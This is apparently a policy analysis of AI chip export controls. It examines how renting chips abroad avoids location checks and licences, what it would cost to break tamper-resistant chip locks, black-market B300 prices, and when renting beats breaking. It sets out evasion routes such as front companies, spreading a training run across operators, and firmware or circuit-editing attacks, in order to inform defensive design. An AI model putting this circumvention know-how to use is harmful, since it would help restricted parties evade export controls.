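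BIS sends agents abroad to inspect hardware, as it did at Megaspeed in June 2025. They can't inspect a site in China without Beijing's agreement, so tampered chips are safer from inspection there than in Johor, though former employees can talk to investigators wherever the chips are. A renter has much less to fear from a hardware inspection, because the chips it uses are unaltered and in the right place, and inspectors would have to find out who was using them.

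Repairs are a more ordinary problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a cluster of 2,400 chips would have about 32 such faults in that time, though not every fault means a dead chip. A renter leaves repairs to the operator, which can normally return broken hardware to the supplier. A company with tampered chips has to find an independent workshop. Reuters reported in 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia's AI chips, including models that the US had never allowed into China.

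## Which chip-governance mechanisms does renting avoid?

Renting avoids mechanisms that check where a chip is or who holds it. A chip that a company rents from a Malaysian operator in Johor is in Johor and held by that operator, so the company doesn't need to tamper with it to pass either check. Renting doesn't avoid mechanisms that restrict what a chip is used for, such as a limit on how much training it can do.

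Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, similarly sort methods of enforcing export controls into checks on end location, end user and end use. Six of their ten methods check location. Their "end user" can be anyone who acquires or accesses computing power, including the operator and its customers. A check that covers only the operator doesn't affect a renter.

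| Mechanism | What it checks | Does renting avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Where the chip is | Yes |
| Operating licence issued to the operator | Who holds the chip | Yes |
| Operating licence tied to a named customer | Who uses the chip | Only if the customer hides its identity |
| Usage meter with a cap | How much computing the chip does | No, but a renter can switch to other chips |
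| Cap on cluster size | How many chips work together | No |
| Workload check | What kind of program the chip runs | No |

### Location

Location verification works by timing a chip's reply to a server, so the result is the same even if the person using the chip is in Beijing. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said that the check would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Burga was responding to privacy concerns, but the feature that protects customers' privacy also prevents the check from distinguishing a Malaysian bank from a Chinese developer.

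Rented chips would pass physical checks too. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy. A smuggler with chips in Shenzhen would struggle to do this, but an operator in Johor could take the chip out of its server and send it to the embassy in Kuala Lumpur. The renter would lose the use of one chip for a few days. In one study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a data centre was already replacing about 0.45% of its chips a year because of faults.

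Renting to Chinese customers doesn't make inspections harder for an operator to pass, because the real servers stay in its building. By contrast, US prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to fool inspectors after the real ones had gone to China.

### Operating licences

The licence that O'Gara and colleagues describe contains a chip's ID number, so that an owner can't use one licence on many chips, but it doesn't name a user. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which each security block generates a random number. The chip's owner would probably pass these numbers to an authoriser, which signs a licence for each one. Nothing in this exchange identifies the person who logs in. An operator in good standing could keep renewing its licences while renting to a Chinese customer,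 who might never notice that the chips need them.

The licensor could change this without redesigning the chip. It could ask the operator to name its customers before each renewal, and refuse to renew if any is a restricted company. The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires similar lists from exporters of H200-class chips to China, and since November 2026 data centres abroad with Chinese customers have also had to identify their end users, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

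These existing requirements are only paperwork, whereas a chip that needs a new licence every week stops working if the operator doesn't provide the required information. But the chip can't check whether that information is true, so a front company would still get a licence unless someone investigated who owned it.

### Limits on use

Renting does not avoid a cap on a chip's operations, because the meter counts them regardless of who orders them. A renter also has less opportunity to tamper than an owner. O'Gara and colleagues worry mainly about people with physical access to the chips, and in a rental the operator has that access. The renter would have to persuade the operator to break the mechanism, which would put the operator's supply of new chips at risk.

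A cap on cluster size limits how many chips can work together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very slow ones to anything outside the group. The slow connections can carry a chatbot's text but not the data chips must exchange in a large training run. A renter could therefore run a finished model for customers but couldn't efficiently train a large new one across many groups.

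O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could adjust such a cap according to what the chip's owner or operator is authorised to do. A Chinese developer could then get around the cap by renting the whole cluster of an operator approved for large training runs. To prevent this, the regulator would have to know who the customer is as well as the operator.

Workload checks are meant to establish what kind of program a chip is running. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a small processor on the chip that holds a signed certificate, with a policy on permitted uses that a regulator could update remotely. Such a policy could allow recommendation systems and forbid training language models, which is roughly the distinction BIS drew in its November rule. The paper argues that traditional export controls have to focus on who gets the chips, not on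 what they do with them. It also warns that remote enforcement could create serious security problems and may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

Caps on computing power have another weakness, whether the user rents or owns the chips. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of it. A cap high enough not to restrict ordinary businesses could allow those uses too.

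### One training run under three mechanisms

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 5,000 H100s in Johor for 90 days and uses them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed:

5,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 operations

At 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough to train a model with about 350 billion parameters. A new rental of this size has needed a BIS licence since 19 November 2026, because its combined TPP of about 79 million is more than six times the threshold in the November rule. The example leaves the law aside and covers only what the mechanisms in the chips would prevent.

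**Location verification alone** doesn't stop any part of the developer's plan. All 5,000 chips pass every check for 90 days, and the developer copies a 700-gigabyte model home. It can then start another run on the same chips.

**Licences tied to named customers** would stop the chips at the next renewal if the operator truthfully named the developer as its customer and the licensor refused. If each licence lasts seven days and the operator already has valid licences when the developer arrives, the developer could do up to 1.2 × 10^24 operations in that time, or about 8% of the run. It could then move its unfinished model to other chips if it found some. If it expected the refusal, it could instead use the week to train a complete model with about 100 billion parameters. With one-day licences, which are closer to what Petrie assumes, that would fall to about 38 billion.

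If the developer rents through a front company that nobody recognises as Chinese, it gets the full 90 days. The length of the licence then makes no difference, and the outcome depends entirely on know-your-customer checks.

If a **usage cap** allows each chip 10^21 operations a quarter, the whole cluster can do 5 × 10^24, a third of the planned run. The chips would stop after about a month, regardless of who rents them. The developer could then settle for a model with about 200 billion parameters, or wait for the allowance to reset each quarter and finish the larger model in the seventh month.

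A third option is to move the unfinished model to another 5,000 chips after a month, and to another 5,000 a month later. The developer would still pay for 450,000 chip-days, so the bill might hardly rise if operators were willing to rent by the month. The difficulty would be finding 15,000 suitable chips. A company that owns just 5,000 governed chips doesn't have this option, so a cap on each chip is easier to get around by renting than by owning.

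A regulator could prevent this by adding up each customer's use across all operators. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which cloud companies report twice a year how many operations each customer has used. They think the companies would probably also need to share information with one another, as banks do to detect fraud. The developer could still use a different front company with each operator, so the usage cap would also depend on identity checks.

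Their audits would also need adjusting to enforce the November rule. A six-month total doesn't show how much computing power a customer had at any one time, which is what the BIS threshold measures.

A cluster cap would be harder to get around by switching chips. If the 5,000 chips were divided into 39 separate groups of 128, one group would need almost ten years to do the whole run. To finish in 90 days, the developer would have to split the run across the groups, using connections designed to prevent that.

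### What the proposals say about remote users

The Chip Security Act doesn't seem to address remote use. The House committee's version, as quoted by Rehman, requires a mechanism that can verify whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern". A chip rented in Malaysia hasn't gone to China, so a mechanism could meet this requirement without affecting renters. Congress has dealt with renters in a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act. According to Tang, its sponsor, Michael Lawler, told colleagues that "physical export controls" don't apply to remote access.

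O'Gara and colleagues list three kinds of attack on location checks: manipulating response times, interfering with the landmark servers and tampering with the chips. They don't list renting, which is reasonable because a renter doesn't need to attack the check. They do consider cloud customers when they discuss workloads. For example, a customer could use confidential computing to prove to a cloud company that it hadn't used certain data, without revealing its code.

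Petrie wants to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, but treats how to decide who is authorised as outside the paper's scope. Petrie suggests only that the authoriser could be a national regulator or a group of countries with an agreement. The same off-switch could therefore stop every Chinese renter or none, depending on the authoriser's policy.

Avellar and Grunewald deal with remote users most directly. They wrote before the November rule and treat checks on cloud customers mostly as a future matter, but the rule has since made those checks relevant. They rate audits of customers' computing use as moderately effective, but give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business, because a well-chosen front company would pass. Both methods rely on company records and require no mechanism in the chip.

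### Tamper resistance and the purpose of location checks

To make location checks harder to cheat, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that each chip be recognised by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a secret key, which an attacker might extract. In small tests, their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. If this works on a large scale, it will make smuggling more difficult, but it won't affect renters, because the chips they use already report their true location. Even strong tamper resistance can't stop remote use if the mechanism checks only location.

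Better location checks could even increase the number of chips available to rent. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if the US could reliably tell where chips had gone, it might not need to restrict sales to third countries. AI Frontiers makes a similar point about countries that are friendly with both the US and China. More chips in those countries would mean more for Chinese companies to rent, unless another rule limits who can rent them. The November rule now sets such a limit for large rentals, but a location check can't show whether an operator is obeying it.

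Supporters of location checks can reply that the checks were meant to stop smuggling, so it isn't a defect that renters pass them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the goal as assurance that a chip's reported location is genuine, and mentions finding stolen or missing chips as one use. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* also presents location verification as a response to large-scale smuggling.

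Pushing a company from smuggling into renting also has an advantage, because the cloud company can still cut off its access. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* points out that a government's control over who uses an exported chip extends only to the first sale, while a cloud company can keep checking its customers and refuse those who fail. Oracle was able to cancel Tencent's contract, but no American company could have cut off access to 100,000 smuggled chips in Shenzhen. Location checks also help control how chips are used. Scher and Thiergart's plan for verifying that countries aren't training very large models starts with locating the chips, since inspectors can't check what undeclared chips are doing.

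The reply is a good argument for location checks, but cutting off a renter works only if it happens in time. If the operator in the example ended the contract on day 60, the developer would still have a saved copy of a model that was two-thirds trained. If the operator waited until day 91, the developer would already have the finished model at home. The operator or the government also has to identify the customer before it can act, which a location check doesn't do.

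## What would it cost to break a governed chip?

Nobody knows what it would cost to break a chip with a strong built-in lock, because nobody has made one. But published designs show which expenses an attacker would face, and which would grow with every extra chip. One of the largest could be buying the smuggled chips, for which traders in China quote prices. In early November 2026 a server with eight B300s sold there for about $2.8 million, or $350,000 a chip.

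### The parts of the cost

An attacker first has to find a method that works on a particular chip design. It pays for this once per design. The money goes on specialists, equipment and the chips they ruin while experimenting. Two hundred ruined chips at $75,000 each, for example, would come to $15 million. The attacker then has to apply the method to every chip it wants to use, and will probably ruin some of those too. For each chip that ends up working:

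cost to break = one-off cost ÷ number of working chips + work per attempt ÷ success rate + chip price × (1 − success rate) ÷ success rate

The success rate is the share of attempts that leave a working chip. At 80%, the attacker makes 1.25 attempts for each working chip, so it ruins one chip for every four it unlocks. The formula leaves out the price of the working chip, because that is part of the cost of owning a chip. It also leaves out the cost of delay, which arises because chips age while the attacker looks for a method.

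Some invented figures illustrate how much the type of method matters. Suppose a software method costs $20 million to find and $10 per chip to apply, and ruins no chips. A laboratory method costs $5 million to find, but each attempt costs $20,000 in work and one attempt in five ruins the chip. Suppose also that a locked chip costs $75,000, about the price of a B300 outside China in November 2026.

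| Working chips | Software method, cost per chip | Laboratory method, cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200,010 | $93,750 |
| 1,000 | $20,010 | $48,750 |
| 10,000 | $2,010 | $44,250 |
| 100,000 | $210 | $43,800 |

The laboratory method is cheaper for anyone who wants fewer than about 340 chips. For 100,000 chips, the software method costs $21 million and the laboratory method costs $4.4 billion. A designer worried about large fleets should therefore first block every method that spreads by software, even if some laboratory methods remain.

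The number of working chips in the formula can include chips owned by several companies. A group that found a software method for breaking the chips could sell it, as people have done with locked phones and game consoles, and spread the $20 million over all its customers' chips. Designers can make this harder by giving each chip its own secret, so that extracting one doesn't unlock the rest.

### Firmware licences on today's chips

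An operator can break Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software at almost no cost by deleting it. The threat of being cut off from new chips doesn't deter a company that already has no legal supply of them.

A licence check in the chip's firmware would be harder to remove. The H100 accepts only firmware with a valid signature and holds secret keys that Nvidia puts in at the factory. Petrie and colleagues have proposed building an off-switch on these features, as the quickest way to get one into use. In a version Ansari describes, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal performance, so 5,000 chips would do the work of 50. Similarly, Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

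Nvidia, however, built these security features to protect cloud customers from one another and from the cloud company's staff. Ansari quotes a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that the features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Petrie also warns that firmware mechanisms have single points of failure that a sophisticated physical attack could target.

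In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported an attack on the secure modes of current Intel and AMD server processors. The attack needed less than $1,000 of equipment. Ansari points out that makers of such systems generally don't intend the protection to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

A firmware licence on present chips is very unlikely to stop a state that has the chips. It could still stop a company that lacks the skills to break it or doesn't want to risk expensive servers. Its main weakness on cost is that attackers might be able to exploit a firmware flaw with software alone, which would make each extra chip almost free to unlock. Nvidia could fix the flaw with an update, but it couldn't make the holder of a smuggled chip install it.

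### Embedded off-switches

Petrie's newer design is meant to force an attacker to do slow, risky work on every chip. It has thousands of security blocks, each controlling a simple but essential piece of logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero. A valid licence raises the allowance, and each operation lowers it by one. At zero, the block stops its piece of logic and the chip's calculations go wrong.

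Defenders of computer systems usually have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that the off-switch reverses this, because the attacker has to get past the blocks one after another without damaging the chip. (Petrie writes in one place that the attacker must defeat every block and in another that disabling most would be enough.) The circuits on an advanced AI chip are also finer than most common circuit-editing machines can resolve. Petrie would put the security transistors right next to the essential ones, so that a mistake in editing is likely to ruin the chip.

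Adding more blocks makes this much more expensive for the attacker. Suppose that each alteration has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the chip, and that the attacker has to alter just over half of the blocks:

share of chips that survive = 0.999^(number of blocks altered)

With 1,000 blocks, the attacker makes 501 alterations and 61% of the chips survive. With 10,000 blocks, the attacker makes 5,001 alterations and only 0.7% survive, or about one chip in 150. At $75,000 per chip, the ruined chips alone would cost about $11 million for every working one. The extra 9,000 blocks would add less than half a percent to the H100's transistor count.

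The work would also be slow. If each alteration took a minute, one machine would need three and a half days for one chip and 95 years for 10,000. The minute and the one-in-a-thousand risk are both invented, and nobody can measure the real figures until someone builds such a chip.

The calculation assumes there is no shortcut. A design mistake shared by all the blocks could be as cheap to exploit as a flaw in firmware, so Petrie recommends mixing several block designs in each chip and auditing the layout. Stealing the keys that sign the licences is another possible shortcut. The chip stores only the public half of the key, which is not worth stealing, but someone who stole the private half from the authoriser could issue licences for any number of chips. Petrie would require several organisations to sign each licence and would use different keys for different batches of chips.

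Ansari doubts that a secure block would fit into 40,000 transistors. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting a chip against an attacker who measures its power use takes extra space, and Petrie's figure seems to leave little room for it. If each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 2.5% of an H100 instead of 0.5%. A manufacturer could probably accept that, but it is well above the "less than 1%" that Petrie cites as an advantage of the design.

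### What Petrie's figures measure

Petrie does give a sum of money, but it is the budget of an imagined attacker. The main threat in the design is a secret $1 billion project, run by a group other than a state, that tries to unlock chips on a large scale. Petrie defines large scale as 10,000 chips or more. Dividing one figure by the other gives $100,000 a chip:

$1 billion ÷ 10,000 chips = $100,000 per chip

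The design is meant to cost more than that to break, but nobody has tested whether it does. This goal is easier to meet if the attacker has to buy the chips out of the same budget. Ten thousand B300s cost about $750 million outside China in November 2026, which would leave $250 million of a $1 billion budget, or $25,000 a chip, for breaking them. At the black-market price in China, the chips would cost $3.5 billion, so the budget would buy less than a third of them.

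Petrie also estimates a time, for a backup type of block that uses no cryptography. This block holds 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence has to contain the 50 bits that the block asks for. With roughly monthly licences, someone who had recorded all of them for five years would know at most half of the secret. That person would still have to guess about 25 bits to forge a licence, which takes around 2^25, or 34 million, attempts. If the block enforces a delay of one second per attempt:

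34 million seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 390 days

Petrie rounds this to a year, which is the time needed to guess one licence for one block near the end of the chip's life. Unlocking a whole chip could take much longer, or much less time if the attacker found a way to avoid guessing.

### Enclosures

An enclosure design makes the attacker defeat one strong barrier on each chip instead of thousands of small ones. The casing holds the chip and a second processor that monitors it, the guarantee processor. If sensors detect that someone is opening the casing, the system wipes its secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

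The cost of breaking an enclosure depends heavily on how often the attacker fails. With $75,000 chips, an attacker who succeeds half the time loses $75,000 of ruined chips for each working one. At a 90% success rate the loss falls to about $8,300, and at 99% to about $760. Practice could therefore cut this loss nearly a hundredfold. It helps less when the attacker has to alter 10,000 separate blocks, because each alteration adds to the risk of ruining the chip.

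The enclosure's designers, whom Ansari quotes, are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. They think it could take several years to develop an enclosure with a high standard of physical security. That figure doesn't estimate how long an attacker would need to open one.

### Three tiers of attacker

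An attacker's skills and equipment determine how much of this work it can do. Ansari distinguishes three tiers of attacker and argues that a mechanism can be useful even if it isn't secure against all of them.

**Commercial actors** want to avoid licence fees or reporting. They mostly look for logical flaws, such as weakly protected firmware or a mistake in the licence check, and may restructure their work to look like something else. Ansari thinks existing techniques can deal with them in principle, if the manufacturer applies those techniques properly.

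**Well-resourced non-state groups** operate in countries where the authorities tolerate them. They can buy equipment that measures a chip's power use or disturbs its circuits, so physical attacks become realistic. Ansari expects them to attack selected chips rather than work on an industrial scale.

**States** have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits or take it apart to learn how it works, but Ansari calls it "economically implausible" for a state to do this to thousands of chips one by one. Ansari gives no price, but this judgement is consistent with the arithmetic for Petrie's design. Ansari is more worried that a state could insert a backdoor during design, manufacturing or packaging. This would put the backdoor in every chip of a production run, so, like a software method, it would have a high one-time cost and a very low cost per chip. Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging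 a sample of finished chips to look for such changes.

China's large internet companies don't fit neatly into one tier. They are commercial actors, but one like Tencent could afford the specialists and equipment of a well-resourced non-state group. Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was more than seven times the budget of Petrie's imagined project. Such a company would also have much more to lose than a secret project if investigators discovered the tampering. A small startup such as INF Tech would more likely have to buy unlocked chips or a finished method from someone else.

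Some of the necessary skills are already for sale in China. The workshops in Shenzhen that repair smuggled Nvidia chips can presumably remove and replace components on a circuit board, though altering circuits inside the chip is far harder. A state laboratory could also develop a method and pass it to companies, which would then pay only to apply it to each chip.

Ansari concludes that tamper resistance should make breaking the mechanism "more expensive than compliance" for the two lower tiers. That standard makes sense for a company that could comply by paying a fee. But a restricted company complies by going without the chips, so its cost of tampering has to be compared with the cost of its next-cheapest source of computing power.

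### What smuggled chips cost

A restricted company can't order governed chips from Nvidia, so it would probably have to buy them on the black market. On that market, the price of a server with eight B300s rose more than fourfold between late 2025 and early November 2026.

| When | Price in China | Price per chip | Price outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (just under $600,000) | about $73,000 | about $500,000 |
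| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | about $125,000 | $550,000 |
| Mid-2026 | over 8 million yuan (over $1.1 million) | about $140,000 | – |
| Early November 2026 | 18.5 million yuan ($2.8 million) | $350,000 | $600,000 |
| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | up to $425,000 | about $600,000 |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million, but out of stock | $375,000 | – |

Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), in *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China*, got the late 2025 and April figures from industry sources. The mid-2026 price comes from a Financial Times report summarized in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Trade wars*, and the early November price comes from another Financial Times report, cited in ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026). The late November price comes from Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in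 China* (2026), which puts the markup at five to six times the US price. 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, relays the December price from the South China Morning Post.

The $2.8 million price almost certainly covers eight chips, although Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, calls the unit a "rack", which often means a cabinet with 72 chips. ServerNews gives the official price of the same unit as $600,000, close to the $550,000 that Pan and colleagues report for an eight-chip server. Indosat reportedly paid about $3 million each for 72-chip racks of the previous model, bought openly, so a smuggled 72-chip rack at $2.8 million would have cost less than a legal one.

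Smugglers also seem to move whole racks. A 72-chip GB300 rack was among the equipment at a data centre in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Such a rack would cost far more than a B300 server.

Enforcement explains much of the rise. Sources told Pan and colleagues that servers became scarce after US authorities prosecuted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026. ServerNews reports that Nvidia later drew up a list of approved customers, which cut the number of customers in Asia by more than half, and that smuggling fell. Most of the increase came before the US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, so the rule can't have caused that part, though buyers may have expected new restrictions.

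Since the rule took effect, chips have been scarce in China and in surplus elsewhere. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers have offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Yet a week later, resellers in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that they had no B300 servers left and that buyers had to settle for H200s, H100s or A100s. The difficulty seems to be getting the chips into China.

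The black-market prices are mostly what traders ask for a few servers, so a large buyer couldn't count on them. Ten thousand B300s have about as much computing power as 25,000 H100s, which is more than 5% of the smuggled computing power that ChinaTalk estimated China had in spring 2026. An order of that size would probably push the price up further, and there might not be a seller who could fill it.

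### How much breaking the black market could pay for

The B300s on sale in Shenzhen don't need an operating licence, so their price includes nothing for breaking one. If future chips did need a licence, someone would have to unlock them before they were worth the full price in China. The difference between prices in China and abroad would have to pay for that:

most a smuggler could pay for breaking = price in China − price abroad − cost of smuggling

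In early November 2026 the two prices were $2.2 million apart for a server, or $275,000 a chip. If a mechanism cost $25,000 a chip to break, that would use up less than a tenth of the difference, and smuggling would probably remain profitable. In late 2025, when the difference was only about $10,000 a chip, the same mechanism would have made smuggling unprofitable. The scarcer the chips are in China, the stronger the mechanism has to be. But a group that could unlock chips in large numbers would make them less scarce, so it couldn't rely on earning the November price for long.

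Older chips limit what buyers will pay for unlocked new ones. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported in June that servers with A100s, a model from 2020, had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. If the servers hold the usual eight chips, that is about $10,000 a chip. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's speed, so matching one H100's computing power with A100s would cost about $33,000. The same computing power would cost $140,000 in B300s at the November price.

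The two prices are five months apart, and A100s use more electricity for the same work and have less memory. Still, a company that can manage with older hardware has a much cheaper option than a new chip, locked or not. A100s already in China will also need a licence only if their owners choose to install the firmware that requires one.

### Time and new generations

Nvidia now releases a new AI chip roughly every year, and a method that works on one design may fail on the next. The attacker would then have to pay the one-off cost again. If it used 30,000 chips spread evenly over three designs, and had to spend $20 million finding a method for each design, the searches would cost $2,000 a chip, the same as if it had only 10,000 chips of a single design. Petrie's mixture of block designs could increase the cost further by making it harder to reuse a method from one chip on another.

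Chips also lose value while a company looks for a way to break them. Suppose a company buys locked chips for $75,000 each when they come out, expects to use them for five years, and needs 18 months to find a method. By then the chips have lost 30% of their useful life, or $22,500 each. That is 50% more than the $15,000 per chip that 200 ruined chips would add to the cost of a fleet of 1,000.

The company could instead wait to buy the chips until it has a method. That avoids leaving them idle, but they may be harder to find by then. A company that waited from late 2025 to November 2026 would have seen the price of a B300 in China rise from about $73,000 to $350,000. It would also be using an older generation of chips than its competitors. A company with only H100s needs about two and a half times as many chips as one with B200s to get the same speed, and has to power, cool and repair them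 all.

The defender also has to wait for new generations of chips. Ansari cites an estimate by other researchers that developing a tamper-resistant meter and getting enough of the new chips into use would take five and a half to eight years. On that timeline, unlocked chips would remain common into the 2030s, and until they wear out, an attacker can look for one before trying to break a lock.

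## When is renting cheaper than breaking?

Renting is cheaper than buying governed chips and breaking them when rents are close to what an operator pays for hardware, electricity and space, because a buyer has those same costs and must also pay for the break. For an H100 used for two years, renting is cheaper if the rent is under about $2.08 an hour, on the assumptions used below. H100s rented for about $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, so breaking them could have been worthwhile if the method was cheap enough. The case for breaking was stronger for newer chips, whose rents were far above cost, and strongest for a company that already held locked chips.

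The comparison assumes that a Chinese company can rent as many chips as it can pay for. US law generally allowed this before 19 November 2026. Since then, suppliers have needed a licence for new rentals above the threshold in the BIS rule. The main example's rental of 10,000 H100s is more than 13 times that threshold.

### Rents in 2026

Operators quote rents per chip-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. Nobody publishes an index of what Chinese companies pay in Malaysia or Japan, so these prices are for the wider market.

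| Chip | Date in 2026 | Rent per chip-hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | March | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| H100 | Mid-October | $2.74 | Completed rentals at neoclouds |
| H100 | Mid-October | $3.53 | Median advertised price |
| H200 | Late November | $6.53 | Going market rate |
| B200 | Early December | $8.92 | Completed rentals |
| B300 | 28 November | $10.85 | Implied market price |

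The March figure is from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a survey of more than 100 operators and customers. Both October figures are from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the advertised price is the median of 36 listings. The H200 rate is from Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The B200 rent is from the index firm Ornn, cited in CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). The B300 price is from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which also puts the B200 at $9.52, about 7% above Ornn's figure.

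A B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so its rent of $8.92 comes to about $3.57 per H100-equivalent, close to the advertised H100 price. The H200's rent is more than twice the H100's, even though it calculates no faster, and its larger memory seems unlikely to explain the difference. The two prices probably come from different kinds of contract or index.

Rents can change a lot within the life of a chip. One-year H100 contracts cost $2.70–$3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. They fell to $1.45–$1.95 by October 2025, then rose to $2.10–$2.70 by April 2026.

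The market cooled in late November. SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. It also offered about 50,000 H200s for roughly $5 an hour, after Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on them. Parekh reports that B300 rents had dropped 24% since mid-October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, while CFi.CN sees no sign that demand is disappearing. The two accounts are compatible, because B200 rents in early December were below their November peak but still 40% higher than three months earlier.

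### Contract length and prepayment

Long contracts are usually cheaper per hour than short ones. In December 2025, renting an H100 cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour on demand and $1.45 to $2.00 on a one-year contract, about a third less. The short-term prices for Blackwell chips are therefore probably higher than what a customer would pay on a two-year contract.

The biggest AI developers typically rent 24,000 chips or more at a time for four or five years, according to SemiAnalysis. Smaller ones usually sign for one to three years. Operators used the shortage to ask for longer commitments. The investor Tunguz reported in 2026 that CoreWeave, a large American neocloud, had raised its prices by 20% and its minimum term from one year to three. The customer contracts behind CoreWeave's August loan average about three years, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's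 Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). SpaceX's leases, however, let either side leave on 90 days' notice.

Customers typically prepay about 25% on contracts of three months or more, so Tencent's reported terms with Oracle, five years with 30% upfront, were close to what other large customers accept.

### Do Chinese customers pay a premium?

No published source measures a premium, but two reported deals give a rough idea of what Chinese customers have paid. Datasection's three-year contract was worth $406 million. If it covers only the 5,000 B200s that Datasection bought, the rent is:

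$406 million ÷ (5,000 chips × 26,280 hours) ≈ $3.09 per chip-hour

Tunguz gives a market price for Blackwell chips of $2.75 an hour in early 2026, a few months after reports of the Datasection contract. At that price, the contract's premium would be about 12%. The premium could be larger, because a three-year contract should cost less per hour than a short rental. There could also be no premium if the contract covers more chips.

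Tencent's cancelled agreement with Oracle works out much cheaper:

$7 billion ÷ (100,000 chips × 43,800 hours) ≈ $1.60 per chip-hour

This is hard to believe for new Blackwell chips. Tencent would have paid $70,000 a chip over five years, about the per-chip cost of building ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. Oracle would have had almost nothing left for electricity and buildings. Either some of the chips were older and cheaper, or the reported total leaves out part of the price.

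Chinese companies became more likely to pay a premium for renting chips abroad in November 2026, when Nvidia reportedly limited its cloud partners' business with them. An operator that can offer them only a limited share of its capacity can charge more for it. Downing wrote that renting abroad and buying permitted chips were both becoming harder for Chinese companies.

### The comparison

Suppose a company needs N chips for T hours. If it rents at p dollars an hour, each chip costs:

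rent per chip = pT

If it buys governed chips and breaks them, each chip costs:

cost of breaking and running a chip = F/N + v + (a − r) + hT

F is the one-off cost of finding a method, and v is the cost of working on each chip, including any chips ruined in the process. The company buys a chip for a and sells it at the end for r, so the hardware costs a − r. Hosting, which covers electricity, space and repairs, costs h an hour.

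The most that the company would pay for a method is the value of F at which the two routes cost the same:

F* = N[pT − v − (a − r) − hT]

For the main example, take 10,000 H100s over two years, or 17,520 hours. Assume a purchase price of $35,000, a resale value of $10,000, hosting at $0.60 an hour and $1,000 of work per chip. The company's cost per chip before paying for the method is:

$1,000 + $25,000 + ($0.60 × 17,520) = $36,512

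At $3 an hour, renting a chip for two years costs $52,560. That is $16,048 more than breaking one, so F* is about $160 million for 10,000 chips. At $2 an hour, rent is only $35,040, and breaking a chip would cost more than renting one even if the company got the method for free.

| Rent per hour | F* if the company must buy the chips | F* if it already holds them |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | below zero | $235 million |
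| $2.35 (one-year contracts, March 2026) | $47 million | $297 million |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | $115 million | $365 million |
| $3.00 | $160 million | $410 million |
| $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | $253 million | $503 million |

The assumed $1,000 of work per chip suits a software method or a very reliable physical one. If a laboratory method instead cost $20,000 an attempt and ruined one in five $35,000 chips, v would be $33,750, and the company would pay nothing for the method unless rent exceeded $3.95 an hour.

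### Why a competitive rent leaves little to spend

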